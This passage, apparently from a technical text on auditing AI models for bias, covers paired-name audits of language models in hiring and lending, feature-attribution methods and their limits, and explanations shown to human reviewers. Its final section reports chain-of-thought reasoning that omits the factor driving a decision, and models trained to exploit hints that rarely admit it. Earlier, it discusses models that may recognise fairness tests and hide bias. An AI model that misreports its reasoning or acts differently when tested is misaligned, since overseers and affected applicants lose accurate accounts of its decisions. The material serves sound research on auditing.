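When the decision is yes or no, most pairs get the same answer twice. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version from group A, c the number in which it approves only the version from group B, and n the total number of pairs. Then

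effect size = (b − c) / n

The effect equals the difference between the two groups' approval rates. If 1,000 pairs produce 60 flips in favor of group A and 30 in favor of group B, the effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the attribute has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Over b + c tosses, the difference b − c averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing the difference by its standard deviation and squaring the result gives

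statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example this is 900/90 = 10. An attribute with no effect would produce a statistic at least this large about 0.16% of the time, so p is about 0.0016. (Many auditors, including Gao and colleagues, first subtract 1 from the size of the difference, which here lowers the statistic to 9.3 and raises p to 0.0022.)

Alone, this result easily passes the usual threshold of 0.05. But suppose the auditor tested 100 attributes, as an automated search for unstated factors might. Even if none of them mattered, about five would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005, so the 3-point effect no longer passes. At the same flip rates, the auditor would need about 1,220 pairs for the effect to pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings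 among those the auditor reports, rather than the chance of reporting any false finding.

Counting flips without looking at their direction is a mistake, because language models sometimes change their answers even when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit of clinical agents in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated, identical requests led to a different action, depending on the model. They recommend measuring and reporting this "noise floor". Random noise adds about equally to the flips in each direction (b and c), so it doesn't create an effect but makes a real one harder to detect.

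Gao and colleagues' data show why the direction of changed decisions matters as well as their number. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to real US job postings and identical except for the name, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 gave different answers on 1,396 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The much newer GPT-5.4-mini did so on more pairs, 1,775, but they split 871 to 904, so the gap was close to zero. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each posting, so the researchers checked their results by resampling whole postings.

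### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

The broadest recent audit, Wang, Shen and Thaler's *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), covers occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. It departs from the strict paired design by asking each model to choose between two different candidates whose résumés explicitly state their gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices. A logistic regression then separated the weight of each attribute from the weight of education, experience, grades and skills.

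Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and human norms, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often. The gender effect means that a woman is chosen over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time. This advantage is worth roughly as much as one year of education, but less than three months of work experience.

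Human employers behave differently. A meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark found 32% fewer positive responses for Black applicants, 41% fewer for disabled applicants and 4% more for women. The comparison is loose because those experiments measured how often employers responded to fictitious applications, not forced choices between two candidates.

To find out where the effects come from, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their *base* versions, which were trained only to predict text. The table gives the weights in log odds.

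| Attribute or qualification | Base | Instruction-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that this training amplifies the role of demographics, which is true of the decisions a deployed model makes. But the result is weak evidence that tuning made demographics more important relative to merit, because the base models barely responded to anything on the résumé, and tuning increased the weight of qualifications by nearly as much as the weight of demographics. The advantage for women, measured in years of education, rose only from about 1.2 to 1.3 years, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 to 0.9.

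They also suggest why disability fares worst. In the safety-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data, examples advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than similar examples for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by retraining a model on balanced data.

### Why résumé audits disagree

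Other audits report effects of different sizes, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate.

| Audit | How the model learns the identity | Decision | Result |
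|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated outright | Choose one of two candidates | Favors women and Black candidates, penalizes disabled ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone screen, yes or no | GPT-3.5 favors White names by 2.1 points; 13 newer models range from no clear gap to 3.0 points in favor of Black names |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptive words | Estimate a salary | Estimates for men are 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
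| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated outright | Recommendation from 1 to 10 | Depends on the wording of the job advertisement |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in training after 2023. But their evidence for the earlier direction comes from a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women and minorities. The two teams may have tested different versions, and Gaebler's team gave the model whole applications with interview transcripts, so a difference in version or task could explain the conflicting results.

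Résumé wording accounts for most of the apparent contradiction between GPT-4o-mini's results in two of the audits. The model favored women by 1.9 points in Gao's phone screens but gave men salaries about 1% higher in Keita's audit, where the male résumés also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones had words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied wording and stated gender separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates by 1.0% or more, while a male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect.

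The gender gap in salary estimates doesn't disappear for every model. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised DeepSeek's estimates by 1.5% when the prompt told it to act as an ordinary recruiter, yet a DeepSeek model in Gao's audit favored women by 2.1 points in phone-screen decisions. These results can both be true if salary estimates follow the labor market, where women earn less, while phone-screen decisions follow what the model learned about fair hiring. In that case, an audit of one decision wouldn't reliably predict bias in the other.

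The wording of a job advertisement can change which group a model favors. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, models gave women an average score of 6.72 and men 6.85 when the posting used words such as "competitive", but gave women 7.53 and men 7.11 when it used words such as "supportive". Black candidates outscored White candidates by 1.29 points under inclusive wording and by 0.09 under phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty on non-White candidates, but that is misleading because every non-White group still scored at least as high as the White group. Realistic details about an employer can also bring back a bias that an instruction had suppressed.

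### Auditing the audit

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposed that much of this disagreement comes from the format of the question. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for financial aid under names that signaled race and gender. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than White ones on a five-point scale. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions below White ones. When they divided $10,000 among appeals that differed only in the race the name signaled, the typical model split it equally every time. When the appeals also differed in content, which disguised the test, equal splits became rare and the average racial gap grew from $36 to $121.

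Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using 12 profiles for each domain and 40 names. The models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In lending, profiles with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074), which an auditor who had run only that test would have reported as a bias.

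A finding of no difference means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish the two smallest, 0.05 and 0.10, from zero. With extra hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the 0.067 positions Lukk had reported for Asian names. Their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise for them to do the same. They also didn't fully explain why the aid study came out differently. They allowed ties in rankings, and when they reran Lukk's appeals, the estimates went in the same directions as the original ones, but their intervals included zero.

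When models treat otherwise identical applications equally in an obvious test but not in a disguised one, the equal treatment is usually read as a sign that they recognize the test and hide their bias, though they may simply tie applications that differ in nothing relevant. Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied the candidates in 100% of these comparisons, just as they did when only race differed. This result fits both explanations, because the models described both kinds of comparison as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked in an open question what the request was for. Either way, an obvious side-by-side test can't measure a preference that would show up only between unequal candidates.

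Whether models appear to recognize a fairness test also depends on how the auditor asks. The models classified 74% of placebo rankings, which contained no demographic contrast, as fairness tests when given multiple-choice options, but only 5% when answering in their own words.

Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The data are too noisy to show which effect is really larger, but an audit that always listed White candidates first could easily report position bias as racial bias. Auditors can prevent this by putting each group in each position equally often.

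In a check on wording, the schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, so those names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one reworded instruction. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01.

Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, and none of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They could rule out all but small differences in pain ratings, but in their first study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

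### What a swap leaves open

A name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as race, as Keita and colleagues note, and "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. A model that rates a distinctively Black name lower may be responding to the income it associates with that name. Using several names per group keeps one unusual name from determining the result, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also measures how much a model's output varies between names of the same race. But if most of the names for one group suggest lower incomes, adding more names won't separate race from class. Stating race outright avoids that problem, but a model may avoid bias when given an explicit label and still show it when given a name. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions.

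Other attributes are hard to change without changing something relevant. Making an applicant 20 years older means altering graduation dates and either adding two decades of experience or leaving a suspicious gap. A disability may not appear on a résumé unless the applicant mentions it, so the test also measures the reaction to disclosure. Changing a patient's sex in an X-ray requires generating a new image, which may differ in other ways.

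Even a clean swap shows only that the attribute affects the decision, not how. Wang and colleagues found that the models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, but penalized all three groups more when the résumé listed no work experience. That pattern resembles the decisions of an employer who uses group membership to guess at missing information. They leave open whether the guesses are accurate, and comparing decisions can't determine that without data on how the candidates would have performed.

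A paired test can also miss an attribute that affects the decision through features the auditor didn't change. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the teaching applications, differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. The lending model in the previous section, refitted without the column for G, would pass any test that changed only membership of G. Swapping the postcode flag would reveal the proxy. But if the model used ten such flags instead of one, swapping any one of them would move the score only slightly. To find the full effect, the auditor would have to identify all ten and change them together.

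## Reading feature attributions

Before running a paired test, an auditor needs a list of suspect inputs, and usually gets it from feature attributions. A postcode with a large attribution, for example, deserves a closer look. Two of the most common methods are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory.

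### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighborhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by adding random noise to its inputs.
2. Get the model's score for each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores. Its coefficients are the attributions.

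In symbols, LIME finds the coefficients w that minimize

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₚzₚ)² + penalty(w)

The sum runs over the copies z, f is the original model, and the penalty keeps the linear model simple.

After the lender deleted the column for group G and refitted the lending model, an applicant's score was their income minus 0.4, minus another 1.2 if the postcode flag was set. This model is linear, so LIME with a negligible penalty recovers its coefficients, which are 1 for income and −1.2 for the flag. For a model with curves and interactions, LIME's coefficients depend on how much the perturbed copies differ from the original case.

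A Shapley value measures how far an input moved this applicant's score away from the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. With p features, the value for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

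The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the expected score given only the values of the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

### Filling in the missing features

The formula doesn't specify how to compute an expected score when some features are unknown. The *interventional* version draws their values from the whole population, while the *conditional* version draws them only from people who share the known features.

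One applicant belongs to G and lives in the flagged part of the city. Income is unrelated to group and address in this example, so only the flag's part of the score matters. That part is −1.2 for flagged applicants and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have the flag, so its average effect on the score is −0.6. Among members of G, 80% have it, so the average is −0.96.

| Known features | Expected contribution, interventional | Expected contribution, conditional |
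|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Flag only | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Group only | −0.6 | −0.96 |
| Flag and group | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The two features can be revealed in either order, and each feature's attribution is its average effect over both orders. In the interventional version, revealing the flag lowers the expected score by 0.6 in either order, and revealing the group never changes it, so the flag gets −0.6 and the group gets 0. In the conditional version, revealing the flag lowers the expected score by 0.6 if it comes first, but by only 0.24 if it comes second, because membership of G has already made the flag likely. The flag therefore gets −0.42. Revealing the group lowers the expected score by 0.36 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so the group gets −0.18.

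Both pairs add up to −0.6, and either could mislead an auditor. The interventional version correctly identifies the postcode as the input the model uses, but doesn't show that the postcode stands in for group membership. The conditional version reveals a link to the group, but assigns part of the penalty to an input the model never uses. The −0.18 also doesn't measure the harm to the group, whose members score 0.72 points below the others on average.

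The interventional version is probably better for finding proxies, as long as the auditor separately checks what the high-scoring inputs encode. This approach separates the model's reliance on an input from what the input encodes, which the conditional version mixes together.

Each version also has a practical drawback. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of these methods, notes that the interventional version makes the model score implausible combinations of features. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is intractable except in special cases. When two features are perfectly correlated, the two versions can differ by any factor, so a reported "Shapley value" is undefined unless the report names the version.

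Integrated Gradients, a method often used on images, has a similar problem because its attributions depend on a single baseline input, such as an all-black image. It adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case. In the lending model, a flagged applicant's attribution for the flag would be −1.2 with a baseline of 0, −0.6 with the population average of 0.5, and zero with a baseline of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same case.

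### What the impossibility results rule out

Auditors often read a zero attribution as proof that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail badly for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's score for this case minus its average score over the baseline.
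- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The problem is easiest to see in a model with one feature, such as income. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, which doesn't show what would happen if the applicant earned slightly more. If the score is far above average but flat around this income, income gets a large attribution even though small changes in it have no effect. Income can also get zero attribution when small changes have a large effect, if the score rises steeply and crosses the average at this income. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

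Now suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of clearing a model that doesn't. The theorem is that, for every such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and flipped a coin would do equally well, with 0.5 for each.

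The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which covers ordinary neural networks but not linear models like the lender's. It also applies only to features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no flag. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them.

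Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output moved unusually far. Then they checked whether the size of the attribution predicted this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular data. No method did well on images, but the image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, whereas a person reading a heatmap looks at whole regions.

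Their alternative is to skip the attribution and query the model. Suppose that the model's output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and that the auditor wants to find any effect larger than ε from changes of up to δ. The auditor tries n random changes and reports reliance if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects real reliance with a probability of at least

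1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L equal to 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 1% from a change of up to 5%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance. That may be manageable for an internal team, but it would be a lot for an outsider who pays for each query. Attributions can still help in deciding which features to query first.

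*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two postcode flags nearly always agree. One training run might put all the weight on flag A and another might put it all on flag B, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking has to place A above B for the first model and B above A for the second, but a stable ranking has to give the same order for both. The only way to meet both requirements is to leave the two flags unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A computer proof checker has verified the proof.

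The size of the distortion depends on the kind of model. For boosted decision trees, which are common in lending, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ, before an empirical correction. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature's attribution is about five times the other's, even though the two carry nearly the same information. For lasso, a form of regression that tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other, the ratio is infinite.

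A postcode near the bottom of a ranking may therefore be near the top after the next retraining. Auditors can reduce this problem by adding up the attributions of related inputs instead of ranking them one by one. In the version of the lending model with ten flags, an applicant who has all ten would get an interventional Shapley value of about −0.14 for each flag. None would stand out, but together they come to −1.4 points. This is an advantage over swapping one flag at a time, although someone still has to recognize which inputs belong together.

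### Testing attributions on planted shortcuts

Researchers can check whether attributions reveal a shortcut by planting one in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. (A *post hoc* explanation is computed after training, without changing the model.) They trained image networks on three tasks: estimating the stage of bone development from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They altered all the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

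To check that a network relied on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images the network had put in other classes. If the network then put more than 85% of these images in the class associated with the signal, it counted as *spurious*. It counted as *normal* if fewer than 10% changed to that class, for every signal and class.

The researchers then took images with the tag and compared heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

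| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag for normal networks as well as spurious ones, so the methods seem to work only if we look at the spurious networks alone. On the dog images, the heatmaps from the two kinds of network are almost impossible to tell apart, and the plain gradient matched the tag better for networks that ignored it. A bright spot on a hospital tag therefore gives an auditor only weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

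The blurred background was much harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues knew exactly where to look on the hand X-rays, but they measured similarities of only 0.13 to 0.21 between the heatmaps and the blurred area.

To simulate an auditor who doesn't know the signal, they used images without it and compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks. They reasoned that if the heatmaps looked alike, nothing would alert the auditor. They conclude that the methods fail here, but their results support this only weakly. For hand X-rays and the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. So the heatmaps from those three methods did differ, and the measures don't include a comparison of two normal networks to show how much difference to expect anyway.

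They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected them with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. Influence functions can reveal a tag only if the auditor picks a test image that has one.

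Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticized these measures and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They showed that heatmaps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal heatmaps on the test for unknown signals (0.996 and 0.991). For their replacement test, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each planted signal on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and had it identify the spurious networks among the rest. It was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images. For images of the affected class without the planted signal, its accuracy with heatmaps alone was 84% to 90%.

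Heatmaps evidently contain information about a shortcut even when the signal is absent from the image, though Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive it. But their classifier was trained to detect a particular shortcut using explanations from 140 networks, half of which had that shortcut. An auditor with one model and an unknown shortcut has nothing comparable, so the practical conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues mostly holds: attributions can help confirm a suspected shortcut, but they are poor at revealing one that the auditor doesn't already suspect.

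Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to more kinds of model. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models built from known formulas, which determine the correct attributions. These attributions still depend on the baseline, which the benchmark has to fix in advance. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on tabular data, including synthetic data, and found that none was best under all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation can produce plausible but inaccurate explanations.

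When nobody knows what a model relies on, researchers often check attributions with a deletion test. They remove the inputs with the highest attributions first and record how quickly the prediction changes. But they have to replace each removed input with something, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. A metal token in an X-ray, for example, might be replaced with noise or a computer-generated guess at the background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests depends heavily on the choice of replacement. Finding a planted shortcut is therefore better evidence that an attribution method works than a high deletion score. A lender could plant an artificial proxy in a copy of its training data, retrain the model on that copy and see whether its attribution method finds the proxy.

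Good average accuracy can also hide worse explanations for some groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined explanations from SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' skill. For needle handling, the explanations' reliability was about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones, where 1 is perfect. Lenders could run the same check on protected attributes such as race or sex. If explanations are less faithful for one group, rejected applicants in that group are more likely to get the wrong reasons, and an auditor is less likely to find a proxy that harms them.

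### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful attribution is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. The table gives the median answers.

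| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores leaned toward rejecting the spurious model. Heatmaps lowered the median rating by a point, with or without a warning, but only to 3, the neutral answer, which wouldn't stop a deployment. Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure. Without any explanation, participants who had been warned rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

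Evidence from clinicians is more limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The study tested heatmaps only with a useful model, so it doesn't show whether they protect clinicians from one that relies on a shortcut, but such a small gain gives little reason to expect much protection.

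*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment for lending, which compares a model that uses a protected attribute openly with one that uses a proxy. The researchers took real loan applications from the lending website Prosper and added an artificial gender, correlated with repayment so that a model would learn to favor men. In the proxy condition, participants and the model saw the applicant's university instead of gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, and attending one counted against the applicant.

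Each of the 350 participants judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. Next, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed a common test of fairness between men and women. Some of those in the proxy condition also saw how strongly each university was associated with gender, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

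The bar charts came directly from the weights of a logistic regression, so they explained the model faithfully. Anyone who failed to notice the bias had therefore misinterpreted the charts.

In the table below, the fairness rating is how strongly participants agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the system was fair across genders. Parity is the share of women approved divided by the share of men approved, so a higher number is better for women.

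| Comparison | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender shown: adding explanations | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| University shown: adding explanations | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| University shown, with explanations: disclosing the bias | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| University shown, with explanations: disclosing the bias and the link to gender | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| University shown: explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

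Explanation charts that showed gender helped people see that the model was unfair, but those that showed a university did not. Both kinds made people's decisions less fair. Participants who saw a chart were more likely to accept the model's rejections of women, perhaps because the chart seemed to justify the rejections. Some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." One participant, after learning of the bias, reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

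Disclosing the link between university and gender had the largest effect. However, participants who got explanations and all the disclosures recognized the bias more often than those who got neither, but their decisions were no fairer (last row of the table). The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the damage from the explanations. Practice could account for part of that change, because every participant received some disclosure before the second round. The participants were also online workers rather than loan officers, who might know more about proxies or feel more pressure to follow the model.

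These results suggest that an attribution chart alone may do more harm than good when an organization relies on human reviewers to catch proxies. Reviewers need to know what each feature stands for. Someone who has already measured the link between a college and gender would probably do better to fix the model than to train every reviewer to correct it.

### Which summary a regulator should ask for

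Unlike reviewers, who overrule single decisions, regulators can set conditions on the whole model. But they often can't examine every detail of a model with hundreds of inputs. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what summary of the model a regulator should demand when its aims differ from the lender's.

In one model of lending regulation, the lender wants accurate predictions, and the regulator also wants a smaller gap between groups. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few chosen variables. It can dictate the coefficients in that regression, and the lender then picks its preferred model among those that comply. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the lender follows the regulator's instructions for the part of the score the regression captures and chooses the rest freely. In a hiring example, a company that sees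 only how a college degree affects the score has no control over how the algorithm treats gaps in a résumé. If those gaps correlate with gender, a disparity can remain.

The obvious choice is a summary that captures as much of the score as possible, which is what most explanation tools aim for. Blattner and colleagues prove that this is generally the wrong goal. The regulator should choose the variables that best explain the difference between the score it wants and the score the lender wants. When the disagreement is about a gap between groups, this means choosing the variables x that minimize the average of

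(group membership − linear function of x)²

In other words, the best variables are those that reveal who belongs to which group, even if they contribute little to the score.

The lending model shows why. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 2 points and the regulator can see only one variable. Income accounts for about 92% of the variation in scores, so a summary designed to capture as much of that variation as possible would report income and leave out the flag, and the model would appear unbiased. A summary designed to explain group membership would report the flag, since income is unrelated to the group. The regulator would see its coefficient of −1.2 and could order the lender to remove the flag, which would close the 0.72-point gap.

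Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per person. Without constraints, a lender using a complex model would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A general-purpose summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one targeted at group differences reduced it to nearly zero. Forcing the lender to use a simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

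This is a good argument against requiring simple models by default, though the theory allows for exceptions. A simple model is better when the regulator's disagreement with the lender is harder to summarize than the score the regulator wants. The approach also requires the regulator to know what it is worried about and to have data on group membership for choosing the variables. In this study, the researchers had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Equalizing approval rates is also a different goal from removing spurious proxies, because it can require the lender to ignore real differences in risk.

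The theory also assumes that the summary is an accurate regression of the lender's actual scores. Several studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite have shown that developers can manipulate post hoc explanations, so a regulator should compute the summary itself from the scores instead of accepting one from the lender.

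## Checking the reasons a language model states

Language models can explain a decision in words as well as in scores. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can leave out the factor that most influenced the decision, but a loan officer may still treat it as a record of how the model decided because reading it requires no training in statistics.

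Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85% of cases and their ages in 62%, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation presented her age as an advantage, and none mentioned gender.

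### Why the deciding factor can go missing

A language model computes each word or piece of a word from all the text before it, including the prompt. A name at the top of a loan application can therefore influence every later sentence without appearing in any of them. The model may describe a debt as manageable after one name and the same debt as a serious concern after another. In each case the decision follows from the stated reasoning, so a reader has no reason to suspect that the name affected it. Training does little to prevent this, because it mostly rewards good answers rather than accurate accounts of what produced them.

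*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three. The tests most relevant to proxies check whether the reasoning mentions a factor that demonstrably changed the answer.

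### Planting a hint

The easiest way to know what influenced a model's answer is to add the influence yourself. Turpin and colleagues were the first to use this method to test models' stated reasons, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

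In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to that answer, they counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

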